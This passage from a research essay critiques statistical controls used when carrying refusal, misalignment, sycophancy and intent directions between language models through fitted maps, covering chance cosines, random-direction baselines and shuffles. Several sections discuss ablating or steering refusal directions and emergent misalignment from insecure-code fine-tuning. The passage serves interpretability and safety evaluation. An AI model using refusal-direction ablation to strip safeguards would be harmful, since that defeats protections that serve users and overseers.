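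Fit a map on the scrambled pairs. With no more prompts than dimensions, an unpenalised fit is exact as before, and it carries A's difference of means exactly onto B's. With many prompts, the only remaining covariance between the two models comes from the classes. If a share $p$ of the prompts is harmful, that covariance is $p(1-p)\, r_B r_A^\top$, and the least-squares map tends to

$$M = p(1-p)\; r_B\, r_A^\top\, \Sigma_A^{-1}$$

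where $\Sigma_A$ is the covariance of A's activations. Multiply this by any vector $v$ and the result is a number times $r_B$. For $v = r_A$, the number is positive, so the carried direction has a cosine of 1 with the native one. In fact almost every direction in A, whatever it means, comes out parallel to B's refusal direction or exactly opposite to it.

A map fitted on harmful and harmless prompts can thus build the target's own axis. Testing on new prompts doesn't reveal this, because new harmful and harmless prompts differ in the same way as the old ones. Held-out R² doesn't reveal it either. If the class difference accounts for 10% of B's variance, a map that captures only that difference has an R² of at most 0.1, yet the cosine between the mapped direction and B's own is close to 1.

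Hiding the labels from the map doesn't help either. Row $i$ is a harmful prompt in both models or in neither, so the pairing itself contains the class. In Armstrong and colleagues' main result, a map fitted on ordinary questions recovered 54% of the target's own refusal effect, and adding unlabelled harmful and harmless prompts raised this to 102%. They take this transfer as evidence that the mechanism of refusal corresponds across models. The 54% is hard to explain by class membership, since the questions were not a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. But we would expect the rise to 102% even if the models had only the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts in common, though they may share more than that. The control with random source directions used only the map fitted on ordinary questions, so it didn't test whether the map fitted with harmful prompts also sends unrelated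 directions towards refusal.

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, found some evidence of this in practice. They used ridge maps, fitted on harmful and harmless prompts, to carry refusal directions between transformers and state-space models, which pass information along the text through a recurrent state instead of attention. Even a random source direction, once mapped, could have a cosine of up to 0.515 with the target's refusal direction. They concluded that the map was biased towards the target's refusal axis and that cosine was not a reliable measure of transfer.

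Model stitching, which uses a trained map to join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, has a similar problem. *Model Stitching* (2023) notes that in image classifiers, the map may only need to transfer the class information. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) successfully stitched networks trained on entirely different tasks and kinds of data, and even clustered random noise, into image classifiers. Clustered noise is close to the scrambled case above, because the only information it contains about an input is which cluster the input belongs to. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes the failure to standard stitching not accounting for which changes to an input each model ignores. The parallel isn't exact, since stitching usually trains the map on the task itself, while ridge regression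 only fits it to predict activations.

### What the ridge penalty changes

A penalty on large coefficients stops the map from fitting noise, but this only partly solves the problem.

Let $s_i$ be the sum of squares of A's centred activations along its $i$-th principal axis. Ridge regression multiplies the fit along that axis by $f_i = s_i/(s_i + \lambda)$. For unrelated models and coin-toss labels on the fitting prompts, the cosine becomes

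$$\cos \approx \sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}, \qquad k = \frac{\left(\sum_i f_i\right)^2}{\sum_i f_i^2}$$

Here $k$ is the participation ratio of the shrinkage factors, calculated with the same formula as effective dimension. With no penalty and $n$ above $d$, all the factors are 1 and $k = d$. As the penalty grows, $k$ falls, but no lower than the effective dimension of A's activations on those prompts. If that dimension is 50, the chance cosine for 5,400 prompts can fall from 0.62 to about 0.10.

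The cosine cannot fall further, because it ignores length. If the models are unrelated and a researcher chooses the penalty by cross-validation, the procedure will probably pick the largest penalty available and shrink the map to almost nothing. But scaling the carried direction back to unit length undoes the shrinkage. With few prompts and evenly spread variance, the penalty shrinks every axis by about the same factor, so the cosine on the fitting prompts stays near 1.

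For related models on new prompts, a well-chosen penalty raises the chance cosine because it improves held-out $R^2$, which raises the floor of $\sqrt{R^2}$. In the scrambled case, the penalty has almost no important effect, because adding a multiple of the identity matrix to $\Sigma_A$ in the formula for $M$ still leaves every output parallel to $r_B$.

### What the rotation constraint changes

Bosco and Srinivasan chose a rotation map for this reason. They argue, partly correctly, that a rotation cannot synthesise a direction because it can only turn a space.

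A rotation keeps perpendicular vectors perpendicular. If it maps 2,048 perpendicular directions that span A's space into B, the squares of their cosines with $r_B$ add up to at most 1, so the typical cosine is at most about 0.02. A rotation therefore can't send most directions in A close to B's refusal direction, as a ridge map can.

A rotation can still send one direction onto a chosen target, and in the scrambled case it does this to the refusal direction. With enough prompts, the matrix $Y_c^\top X_c$ is roughly a constant times $r_B r_A^\top$. Its leading singular vectors are then the two refusal directions, and the fitted rotation turns one onto the other. A rotation fitted on harmful and harmless prompts can therefore give a cosine near 1 even when the models share nothing but the classes.

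Rotations also overfit. Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, show that with many dimensions and few inputs, the best-fitting rotation makes two representations look closer than they are. Their worst case is a pair of unrelated representations. For that case, the size of the effect is easy to check. Suppose that both models have width $d$ and independent activations with unit variance along every axis. For random labels on the fitting prompts, the typical cosine is the sum of the singular values of $Y_c^\top X_c$ divided by $\|X_c\|_F \|Y_c\|_F$, which is about $nd$. Each entry of the matrix is a sum of $n$ random products and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}$. When $n$ is well above $d$, random matrix theory puts the average singular value at $\frac{8}{3\pi}\sqrt{nd}$, and there are $d$ of them, so

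$$\cos \approx \frac{8}{3\pi}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} \approx 0.85\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

This agrees with Pospisil and colleagues' result. Their constant for the error in the squared distance is $16/(3\pi)$, which is twice as large because the squared distance contains twice the cosine. If $d$ is A's width, B is twice as wide as A, and $n$ is well above both widths, the constant rises from 0.85 to about 0.93. When $n$ is at most $d$ and both are large, a similar calculation gives $1 - n/(4d)$.

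The table gives the chance cosines for two unrelated models of width 2,048 when the prompts used for fitting are labeled by coin toss. At 5,400 prompts, the rotation's cosine is slightly below the simple formula's 0.52 because $n$ is only 2.6 times $d$.

| Fitting prompts | Unpenalised least squares | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 5,400 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 20,480 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
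| 204,800 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Restricting the map to a rotation lowers the chance cosine surprisingly little. Uneven variance lowers it more. If both models' activations spread evenly over only 50 axes, one can replace $d$ by 50, and the rotation's chance cosine at 5,400 prompts falls to 0.08.

This inflation can affect conclusions about real models. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for it in a comparison of language and vision models that used the best-fitting rotation, the correlation between similarity and capability fell from 0.89 to 0.39. Scoring concepts left out of the fit avoids the in-sample part of the problem. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fits a rotation on the directions for one set of words and steers with the directions for other words that share no stem with the first set.

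A fitted rotation is also sensitive to scale. It minimises total squared error, so the axes with the most variance largely determine the fit, and a refusal direction along lower-variance axes may be mapped almost anywhere. When Bosco and Srinivasan fitted rotations on raw activations, the refusal directions mapped from Llama and Mistral into Falcon-Mamba had cosines of 0.68 and 0.35 with Falcon-Mamba's own. After they rescaled every coordinate to the same variance, both cosines were 0.998. They consider this rescaling necessary for a meaningful fit, which is reasonable when two architectures use such different scales. But rescaling also tends to spread the variance more evenly, which gives the rotation more freedom to match directions by chance. The prompts used for fitting also included the classes that define the refusal direction.

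Bosco and Srinivasan also report that, across held-out categories of harm, the carried probe's accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with that of the target's own probe. They argue that if the map had only found the target's axis, the two probes wouldn't do badly on the same categories. This seems mistaken, because a carried probe along that axis gives the target's activations nearly the same scores as the target's own probe, so it would also do badly where that probe does.

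Comparing the two kinds of map can still be useful. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026), which aligns a model's activations on claims in different languages, replaces its rotation with a ridge map in one control to test whether the map generalises because of the constraint. On new prompts, the floor of $\sqrt{R^2}$ also applies to a rotation, with R² computed after the best rescaling, so a rotation that predicts B's activations well will also map arbitrary differences of means well.

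### How much of a reported cosine is about the concept

Suppose a paper maps a refusal direction from one model into another and reports a cosine of 0.96 with the second model's own refusal direction, using prompts outside the fit. The map's held-out R² is 0.48. If the prompts were labelled at random instead, the cosine would still be about 0.69, which reflects only the quality of the map. The difference between 0.69 and 0.96 may not be due to refusal either.

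However, a real contrast has an advantage over a coin toss that has nothing to do with what the contrast means. As before, a native direction is a systematic difference between the classes, here with squared length $\delta^2$, plus noise with squared length of about $4V/n$, where $V$ is B's total variance within a class. Suppose that the map carries the systematic part perfectly, because its fitting prompts included similar differences, and carries the noise only as well as it carries anything else. Then

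$$\cos^2 \approx \frac{\delta^2 + R^2 \cdot 4V/n}{\delta^2 + 4V/n}$$

With 256 prompts and $\delta^2$ equal to 10% of $V$, the cosine is 0.96. The calculation does not depend on the concept being refusal, so a direction separating English prompts from Spanish ones, or long prompts from short ones, would match equally well if the difference were as large and the map's fitting data covered it. More prompts would bring all of these cosines closer to 1.

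The test of the concept is therefore how far its score exceeds the scores of other real contrasts of similar size, computed from the same number of prompts and passed through the same map. If language and length also reach 0.96, the refusal result shows that both models represent a difference between the two sets of prompts and that the map captures it. A cosine well below 0.69 would be more surprising, because it would mean that the map preserves refusal worse than it preserves an arbitrary split of the prompts.

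## Experiments that use random directions as the control

Because a fitted map can easily inflate a cosine, many researchers prefer to show that a direction carried over from another model changes what the target model does. Behavioural effects also have a null distribution, because a large enough push in any direction will change a model's output, and some of those changes will count as successes. The usual control is to push the model equally hard along a random direction. How informative this control is depends on how researchers draw the random direction and define "equally hard".

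### Five ways to draw a random direction

The simplest way to choose a random direction is to draw each coordinate from a standard normal distribution, which makes every direction equally likely. If a push along such a direction has no effect, the effect of an equally long push along the carried direction can't be explained by length alone. This is a fairly weak test because the variance of activations is so uneven. If 50 of model B's 4,096 axes hold nearly all the variance, only about 1.2% of a uniformly random direction's squared length lies along them on average. Most of the push is therefore along axes where B's activations hardly vary, and Lee and Heimersheim found that GPT-2 small is less sensitive to pushes of this kind.

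A covariance-matched direction doesn't have this handicap. To draw one, take B's activations on many ordinary prompts, subtract their average, multiply each by its own random number $g_i$ from a standard normal distribution, and add them up:

$$u = \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,(h_B^{(i)} - \bar h_B)$$

The covariance of $u$ is proportional to that of the activations. This match matters especially for ablation, which projects a direction out of the residual stream instead of adding it. On average, a uniform direction carries $1/d$ of B's variance, and a covariance-matched one carries about $1/d_{\text{eff}}$. For $d$ = 4,096 and an effective dimension of 50, these shares are 0.02% and 2%. Ablating a uniform direction therefore has almost no effect, and ablating nearly any real direction will have a larger one.

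A random direction can also be the difference between B's activations on two randomly chosen real prompts. This difference has the same covariance as B's activations, up to a constant factor, and keeps structure that a normal distribution misses, such as clusters. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, used this kind of baseline within single vision encoders. They estimated the direction of a change, such as from two to three, in one kind of image (say, handwritten digits) and took its cosine with the same change in another kind (say, hand gestures). For comparison, they replaced the second set of changes with differences between random pairs of images. Across 46 encoders, the change from two to three always had a higher cosine than the random pairs within one kind of image, but only 47% of the time across kinds.

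A random pair is equally likely to come in either order, so its average cosine with any fixed direction is zero. Comparing averages, as Sonthalia and colleagues did, is therefore close to testing whether the real average is above zero, and cosines as low as 0.03 passed. For a single carried direction, the spread of the random-pair cosines is more useful than their average. If half the prompts in the pool are harmful and half are harmless, half the random pairs will have one of each, so they will contain the concept that the control is supposed to lack. Drawing both prompts in a pair from the same class avoids this.

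The fourth kind of control is a random direction with its component along the native direction removed. If it reproduces the effect, the effect doesn't need the native direction. For a uniform random direction in 4,096 dimensions, only about 1/4,096 of the squared length lies along the native direction, so removing that component produces nearly the same control. The removal matters more for covariance-matched directions, which can overlap much more with the native one.

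All four are directions in B's own space, so none of them tests the map. Testing it requires a random direction in A, carried through the same map as the real one. A ridge map fitted on harmful and harmless prompts can send almost every source direction towards B's refusal axis, and only this control would reveal that. Ideally, the random source direction should match A's covariance, because a uniformly random one lies mostly along axes that the ridge penalty shrinks.

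### Matching the size of the push

Researchers usually give the random direction the same norm (length) as the real one. But vectors of equal length can differ greatly in how much they disrupt a model's replies. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) found a direction in several models for whether someone sharing a thing they have made wants recognition or a critique, and steered with it. As a comparison, Kwon steered at the same length along an axis that favours opening words of praise over openings that offer feedback. Steering along this comparison axis left only 2 of 24 replies coherent in Qwen2.5-7B, while in Llama-3.1-8B all 24 stayed coherent and the behaviour hardly changed.

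The alternative is to match by side effect, as Sadeghi and Becker did by equalising the disturbance to unrelated text. For a small push of length $t$ along a unit vector $u$, the disturbance, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token predictions before and after, is approximately

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,t^2\, u^\top F u$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. Equal side effects therefore require $t$ to be proportional to $1/\sqrt{u^\top F u}$. A uniform direction, to which the model is fairly insensitive, gets a longer vector than under norm matching and becomes a harder control to beat. The drawback is that a very long vector may take activations to places where they never normally go. It seems best to report both, but the steering experiments below match only by norm.

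### Misalignment directions that random ones can replace

*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) reports the clearest negative result. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can start to misbehave on unrelated prompts. Syed fine-tuned four models from different families, with about 1 to 3 billion parameters, on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. Syed measured misbehaviour by counting how many responses to 115 prompts contained code or references to insecure coding patterns. The count rose from 4 in every model before fine-tuning to between 43 and 76 afterwards.

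The misalignment direction is the fine-tuned model's average activation minus the original model's, at the last layer and on the same 115 prompts. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned model's activations cut the count by between 21 and 51 responses. Syed then fitted ridge maps on the same prompts, with a penalty of 1.0, and used them to map each model's direction into the other three models. Six of the twelve mapped directions cut the count, by between 13 and 46 responses.

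Each of these successes was tested against three controls of the same norm: a random direction, an orthogonal direction, and a real direction from the wrong layer or the wrong source model. Syed counts a direction as specific only if every control achieves less than 50% of the reduction that the direction achieves.

| Direction used | Fewer responses with code | Random control | Orthogonal control | Wrong layer or source |
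|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's own | 38 | under half | under half | under half |
| Llama's own | 51 | under half | under half | under half |
| Ministral's own | 38 | under half | under half | under half |
| Gemma's own | 21 | half or more (under half on three other seeds) | under half | under half |
| Gemma to Qwen | 43 | half or more | under half | half or more |
| Qwen to Llama | 46 | half or more | half or more | half or more |
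| Gemma to Llama | 23 | half or more | half or more | half or more |
| Qwen to Ministral | 25 | half or more | half or more | under half |
| Gemma to Ministral | 20 | half or more | half or more | half or more |
| Ministral to Llama | 13 | half or more | half or more | half or more |

All six carried directions fail the random-direction control, so their effects are not evidence that the models share a misalignment direction. Syed concludes that the directions probably disrupt the target model's activations in a general way.

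Regenerating the responses without steering changed the counts by 5 to 11. Half of the 13-response reduction from Ministral to Llama is within that range, so chance could have changed the result for this pair. The last column is also hard to interpret where the control is a direction from the wrong source. If the models share a misalignment direction, one taken from a different source should work too, so a strong effect from this control would be evidence that they share one.

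Syed also ran a control for fine-tuning, by training another copy of Qwen on secure code with identical settings. The resulting direction separated the fine-tuned model's activations from the original's with 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, compared with 99.6% for insecure code. This is good evidence that fine-tuning alone doesn't produce the direction. However, the effect size was 0.0, compared with 95.5 for insecure code. On the prompts used to compute it, a difference-of-means direction always separates the two models' mean activations by the direction's length, so a value this small suggests that training on secure code barely changed the last layer's activations. A stricter control would be to fine-tune on harmless text that changes the model about as much as the insecure code did.

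In the table, a random vector with the same norm as Llama's own direction changed the count by at most 2, while one with the same norm as the direction carried from Qwen to Llama changed it by at least 23. The fine-tuned Llama, the layer and the prompts were the same in both cases. If Syed drew the random directions in Llama's own space, as the description suggests, the main remaining difference is the vectors' length. The carried vectors may have been much longer than Llama's own.

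Vector length would also explain why five of the other six carried directions changed nothing and the sixth changed only one response, since those vectors could have been too short. Syed describes Gemma as a strong donor of misalignment directions and Llama as a receiver, but differences in length could produce the same pattern. Syed doesn't report the lengths, so this is a guess.

The location of the intervention probably matters as well. Syed intervened at the last layer, and apparently only at the final token of the prompt. The change can directly alter only the first token of the response, because no later layers remain to carry it to other positions. A response that would have opened with code may then open with ordinary prose, whatever the vector's direction. Kwon, unlike Syed, tested a similar possibility by removing the first sentence of each reply before scoring it. In Qwen2.5-7B,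 the intent direction's effect was as large as before, so it did more than change the opening in that model.

### Refusal directions that random ones can't replace

Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite for refusal. They used 11 models from five families, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Excluding Mistral-7B as a target leaves 100 of the 110 model pairs for refusal. They repeated the main experiments with five seeds, redrawing the control directions each time.

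The experiment used three controls. The first is a direction drawn uniformly at random in the target's space, and the second is a random direction orthogonal to the native one. For the third, a random source direction with the same norm as the source's refusal direction is added to the activations of one class of prompts. The activations with and without this addition are then mapped to the target's space, and the control is the difference between their averages. It therefore undergoes the same rescaling as the real direction.

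The uniform direction recovered 1% of the native effect on average, and the carried random direction 0%, when each was added at the native direction's working strength. These strengths were substantial, between 0.1 and 0.8 times the typical length of the target's activations. In a sweep over strengths with one seed, the targets refused at most 4% of harmless prompts with carried random directions, compared with 2% with no steering and up to 88% with the native direction.

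The controls for the other tools are easier to pass. A random direction used as a sentiment probe has an accuracy of about 50%, which is chance. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, random directions have a "recovery" of about −150%. Zero on this scale is the model's score without any probe, so guessing among the options gives a value far below zero, and the figure need not mean serious damage.

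The ablation results need more caution. Ablating a uniformly random direction removed none of the target's refusals, but it also removed almost none of the activation. A random direction carried through the map is a better control, because the map's output tends to lie where the target's activations vary. Its recovery was 2%. As noted earlier, the main gap is that no random direction was carried through the map fitted with harmful prompts.

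### Why the two results might differ

The two experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Syed | Armstrong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | about 1 to 3 billion | 1 to 72 billion |
| Prompts for fitting the map | 115 | 5,400, plus 512 in some runs |
| Prompts per source dimension | under 0.08 | about 0.7 to 3.5, without the extra 512 |
| Ridge penalty | fixed at 1.0 | chosen by leave-one-out error |
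| Layer | last | halfway, or three quarters for one model |
| Tokens steered | last token of the prompt | every token |
| Length of the push | length of the carried vector, times 0.25 to 1 | set by the native direction's working strength |
| Behaviour measured | fewer responses with unwanted code | more refusals of harmless requests |

Model size is unlikely to be the reason. Three of Syed's four base models (Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B) are also among the 11. When the map included harmful prompts, the two smallest targets had recoveries of 97% and 102%.

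Syed fitted the map with few prompts per dimension, so it may be poor. That can explain why the carried directions are no better than random ones, because a poor map at worst turns the source direction into an arbitrary one. Armstrong and colleagues found that recovery depends heavily on the text used to fit the map. When they fitted a map on school mathematics problems alone, the carried refusal direction recovered 2% of the native effect, much like a random direction. But a poor map can't explain why random directions work so well in Syed's experiment, because a random direction in the target's space never passes through the map.

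A map fitted on few prompts can also work. In the one seed that Armstrong and colleagues ran, a map fitted on 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts still recovered 101%. For their widest source models, 512 prompts is about 0.06 per dimension, similar to Syed's ratio. But because the fitting data included both classes, the match could again come from class membership alone.

The map may still be responsible for long vectors. Syed's formula for it has no offset, so the fit also has to reproduce the models' average activations. The map would then send any part of the source direction that lies along the source model's average to a vector along the target model's average, which can be large. Syed's direction is also a difference between two versions of one model. If the map was fitted on activations from only one version of each model, nothing in its fitting data resembled that difference.

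The remaining differences are the length of the steering vector, the layer and tokens steered, and the behaviour. The behaviour could matter a lot, since it is easier to stop a model from doing something than to make it do something specific. Many kinds of disruption might stop a model from inserting unrequested code, but few would make it write that it can't help with a request. In Syed's experiments, even the native directions hardly induced the behaviour. Adding them to the original models raised the count from 4 to 14 in Qwen and did not raise it in the other three.

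Nobody has tested these explanations separately. The refusal ablations don't settle the last one, because their uniform control was too small. A fairer test would add random vectors at the working strength while the model reads harmful prompts, and count how many refusals disappear. To test the effect of the push's length, one could rerun Syed's experiment with every carried vector rescaled to the native vector's length.

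### A high cosine from a map that predicts badly

Kwon reports a smaller case that falls between these two. Kwon fitted a linear map from Qwen2.5-3B to Llama-3.1-8B on some of the messages and used it to map Qwen's intent direction into Llama. The mapped direction had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with Llama's own intent direction. When the sender wanted recognition, Llama normally left out unsolicited feedback in 56% of its replies to held-out messages. This rose to 100% with the mapped direction and to 69% with a random direction of the same norm.

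The random direction achieved 30% of the carried direction's gain, which would pass Syed's 50% rule. With at most 60 messages, a rise from 56% to 69% could also be noise. The map's negative held-out R² is a more serious problem. The messages used to fit the map probably included both classes, in which case a map that captured only the difference between the classes could still give a high cosine. The random direction was apparently drawn in Llama's own space, so comparing against it can't detect this. Carrying a random Qwen direction through the same map could. Kwon calls the result exploratory and doesn't claim that the map reconstructs Llama's activations, which seems right.

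Kwon's experiments within single models show why one random direction is not enough. Kwon counted how many more of 24 replies contained feedback when steering towards wanting a critique than when steering towards wanting recognition. The difference for the intent direction was 14 in Qwen2.5-3B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B. The largest differences among 48 random directions, ignoring sign, were 13 and 15. Most random directions had far smaller effects, so comparing the intent direction with just one of them would probably have made it look much more exceptional than it was.

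The same control can also overturn a result. For another intent, whether someone wants support or practical help, steering raised the share of replies that respected the sender's wish, but a random direction did better in two models. In Qwen2.5-3B, the intent direction scored 6 and one random direction scored 19. In Phi-3.5-mini, the scores were 11 and 16. Kwon reports this as a null result for steering, although a probe could decode the intent from the activations of all six models.

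### Random coordinates

Researchers who compare sets of neurons between models can use random neurons as the control. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, compared 23 models on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with what a user believes. In each model they used labelled examples to select 42 to 101 neurons that help predict sycophancy, and reduced these to their main axes of variation. They then used canonical correlation analysis, which combines the axes of two models, with weights chosen so that the two combinations correlate as strongly as possible. The correlation between these combinations is called the leading canonical correlation.

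On average over pairs of models, it was 0.94 for the neurons' activations and 0.97 for their contributions to the layer's output. With the same number of randomly chosen neurons, it was still 0.67 and 0.82. (The paper's main table gives 0.37 and 0.32 for these two baselines, but its appendix bases its discussion on the higher numbers.) The mean over all the canonical correlations separates the selected neurons from the random ones better, at 0.52 and 0.65 versus 0.22 and 0.23.

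Wang and colleagues suggest that the leading value is high for random neurons because the method picks the most favourable combination, which can find strong correlations between unrelated data in finite samples. This effect is probably too small here. For unrelated normal data with $p$ and $q$ axes and $n$ examples, the leading canonical correlation is about

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{p}{n}\left(1-\tfrac{q}{n}\right)} + \sqrt{\tfrac{q}{n}\left(1-\tfrac{p}{n}\right)}$$

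The comparison used 6,678 examples per model. If all of them entered the analysis, chance alone would give a leading correlation of only about 0.24, even with 101 axes in each model. The rest of the 0.67 obtained with random neurons presumably reflects real similarity between the models that is unrelated to sycophancy, since random neurons in both will respond to things like the length and topic of a text. A leading correlation of 0.94 should therefore be compared with 0.67 rather than with 0 or 0.24.

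Outperforming the random neurons is still a modest result, because the selected neurons had an advantage that isn't specific to sycophancy. In every model, they were chosen to separate the same two classes of examples, so some combination of them was bound to correlate across models. Neurons selected in the same way for an unrelated label, such as whether the text is long or short, would be a better comparison.

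### Neighbouring concepts as rivals

A random direction is a weak control for similar reasons. If B's harmfulness direction has a cosine of 0.3 with its refusal direction, then in 4,096 dimensions that is 19 standard deviations above the mean for a uniformly random direction. A carried direction that captured only harmfulness could therefore easily outperform every random control. Drawing more random directions wouldn't help much, since the highest cosine among a million of them is typically only 0.075.

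The refusal experiments therefore support a fairly limited conclusion. Armstrong and colleagues' result with the map fitted on ordinary questions is good evidence that the carried direction contains information about when to refuse, or about something closely related. It is also good evidence that neither a push of that size nor the map alone produces the refusals. However, none of their controls is a direction for harmfulness, for a disapproving tone or for the style of the datasets that supplied the harmful prompts. Ruling out these explanations would require using native directions for them as controls, applied at the same strength or with the same side effects.

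Kwon's intent direction illustrates how a direction can pass this control without being specific to the concept it is named for. In both Qwen models it beat all 48 random directions. But when Kwon steered towards recognition on messages that explicitly asked for a critique, the share of replies with feedback fell from 77% to 7% in one Qwen model and from 80% to 12% in the other, so the direction acts much like one for withholding feedback altogether. In Llama-3.1-8B the share fell only from 68% to 42%.

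Kwon argues against that reading because the intent direction has a cosine of only 0.09 to 0.13 with a direction fitted to whether the replies contain feedback. The low cosine is some evidence that the two directions differ, but Sadeghi and Becker's sentiment directions had cosines near zero with the native direction and still reproduced most of its effect. A more direct comparison would be to steer with the feedback direction, both on messages that ask for a critique and on messages that don't.

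## Experiments that shuffle the pairing or the labels

A random-direction control replaces one vector and leaves the data unchanged. A shuffle keeps the activations but randomly reassigns either which of model A's activations are paired with which of model B's, or which prompts are labeled harmful. The researcher then repeats the procedure and checks how much of the match remains. Which steps need repeating depends on whether the pairing or the labels were shuffled, and getting this wrong can make a control look much more reassuring than it is.

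### Three shuffles, and what to refit

Suppose the map from A to B uses both harmful and harmless prompts. A shuffled pairing matches A's activation on each prompt with B's activation on some other prompt from the whole set. A shuffle within classes chooses that other prompt from the same class, harmful or harmless. Shuffled labels keep the original pairs but reassign which prompts count as harmful, with the same new labels in both models.

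The cosines in the table follow from the earlier algebra for fitted maps, and assume many prompts.

| Shuffle | Hypothesis it tests | What to redo | Typical cosine on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing, across all prompts | The models' activations are unrelated | The map | Around 0 |
| Pairing, within each class | The models share only the class of each prompt | The map | Close to 1 |
| Labels, the same in both models | The concept matches no better than an arbitrary split | Both directions, and every choice that used the labels | At least $\sqrt{R^2}$ |

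A researcher who shuffles the pairing should refit the map on the shuffled pairs and choose its penalty again. The pairing affects the cosine between the carried and native directions only through the map, because a difference of means doesn't depend on the order of the prompts. Shuffling after the map is fitted on the correct pairs therefore leaves the cosine unchanged. It also lowers held-out R² too much. If a map has an R² of 0.48 and its predictions have the right scale, scoring them against B's activations on the wrong prompts gives an R² of about −0.48. A map fitted on shuffled pairs with a well-chosen penalty would predict little more than the mean and score about 0.

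Even refitting the map isn't enough if the directions come from the same prompts used to fit it. In the earlier case, B's activations are pure noise and A has at least as many dimensions as there are prompts, so the unpenalised fit is exact under any pairing. With the correct pairing, the cosine is 1. With a shuffled pairing, the map sends A's harmful prompts to an arbitrary selection of B's prompts, so the carried direction is the difference between two arbitrary groups of B's activations, and its cosine with B's refusal direction is around 0. A researcher comparing the two cosines would wrongly conclude that the models are related.

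Computing both directions on prompts not used in the fit avoids this. Another option is to treat each mismatched pair as a new prompt with a single label and recompute both directions from those labels. The cosine then returns to 1, which exposes the overfitting.

Researchers can keep the same map between models when they shuffle the labels, because neither ridge regression nor a rotation uses labels. They need to rerun every step that does use them, including any search for the best layer and token position. If they keep the layer and position chosen for the real labels, they compare a single candidate direction from each shuffle with a refusal direction that was the best of perhaps 160.

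Shuffling within classes can't reject the null hypothesis if the score is a cosine between refusal directions, because the null distribution is already close to 1. It can still show whether a result needs more than shared classes. In Armstrong and colleagues' experiment, recovery rose from 54% to 102% when they added harmful and harmless prompts to the fit. Refitting that map with the added prompts shuffled within classes would show how much of the rise depends on matching individual prompts.

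### Pairing words across models

In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2023), Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues used an early version of the shuffled pairing. They fitted rotations from image models to language models on 70% of a set of image classes, each paired with its name. For each remaining class, they ranked 79,059 candidate words and names by closeness to the rotated image vector. With the best models, a correct name was among the top 100 for about 64% of classes, compared with 0.15% for random guessing.

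Li and colleagues tested whether a rotation might align any two sets of vectors. They shuffled which word went with which vector in one language model, OPT-30B, and aligned the shuffled version with the original. A correct word was in the top 100 only 0.11% of the time. Both sets of vectors came from the same language model, so this baseline tests the alignment method but not the link between images and words. Shuffling the image–name pairs would have tested that link more directly, although it would presumably also have scored at chance on held-out classes.

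They also described each word only by its length and frequency, and aligned the image vectors with those descriptions. This scored 0.61%, four times as high as guessing. This kind of baseline is useful because shuffling destroys shallow shared properties along with everything else, so a shuffle can't show how much of a match those properties explain.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow compare shuffled and correct pairings on several scores, and the floors turn out to be very different. Their vectors don't come from contrast sets. A word's vector at a given layer is the direction in which a small push most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, at the same position or later. To compute it, they take the derivatives of the final layer's activations with respect to the activation at layer $\ell$, add them up over later positions,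 and average over many positions and passages of text. This gives a matrix $J_\ell$. If $u_t$ is the vector that the model uses to score word $t$ at its output, the word's vector at layer $\ell$ is

$$v_t = J_\ell^\top u_t$$

Each word has one such vector in every model, so the vectors are paired by word rather than by prompt. A shuffled pairing might pair model A's vector for "dog" with model B's vector for "carburettor".

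They used 23 base language models from five families, with between 160 million and 32 billion parameters. For the steering tests, they used 17 of these models to form 56 ordered pairs, each with models from different families. They fitted a rotation for each pair on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others that shared no stem with them. To test a word, they added its carried vector to the target model's residual stream and recorded how the log-probabilities of 2,499 other words changed. They then did the same with the target's own vector for that word and computed the rank correlation between the two sets of changes.

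| Score | Words it uses | Correct pairing | Shuffled pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased kernel similarity, late layers | 1,456 words, no map | 0.78 | 0.002 |
| Procrustes similarity, late layers | The words used to fit the rotation | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Agreement of steering effects, middle layers | 300 words outside the fit | 0.78 | 0 or below |
| Agreement of steering effects, late layers | 300 words outside the fit | 0.72 | 0 or below |

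All four scores are about the same with the correct pairing, yet one of them has a floor of 0.40.

### Why the shuffled floors differ

Debiased kernel similarity measures, without any fitting, how well two models' tables of word similarities agree. Each table contains the cosines between every two words' vectors, after subtracting the model's average vector. The score is "debiased" because it leaves out the tables' diagonals, which would otherwise make unrelated models look similar in small samples. Shuffling the words in one table therefore gives an average score of 0.

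The spread of the shuffled score around 0 depends mainly on the number of words. A table for $n$ words has about $n^2/2$ distinct entries, so if the entries behaved independently, the standard deviation of the score would be about $\sqrt{2}/n$. For 1,456 words, the standard deviation would be about 0.001 and the 95th percentile about 0.0016, close to the reported 0.002.

The floor is much higher with few words. Murphy and Brostow used only 27 object classes in a similar comparison between language models and the image patches inside Qwen3-VL, a model that takes both images and text. The same formula gives a 99th percentile of 0.12, matching the figure they report from actual shuffles. The average patch activations failed the test, with a correlation of 0.07 with the language models, while the vectors computed from derivatives passed with 0.33.

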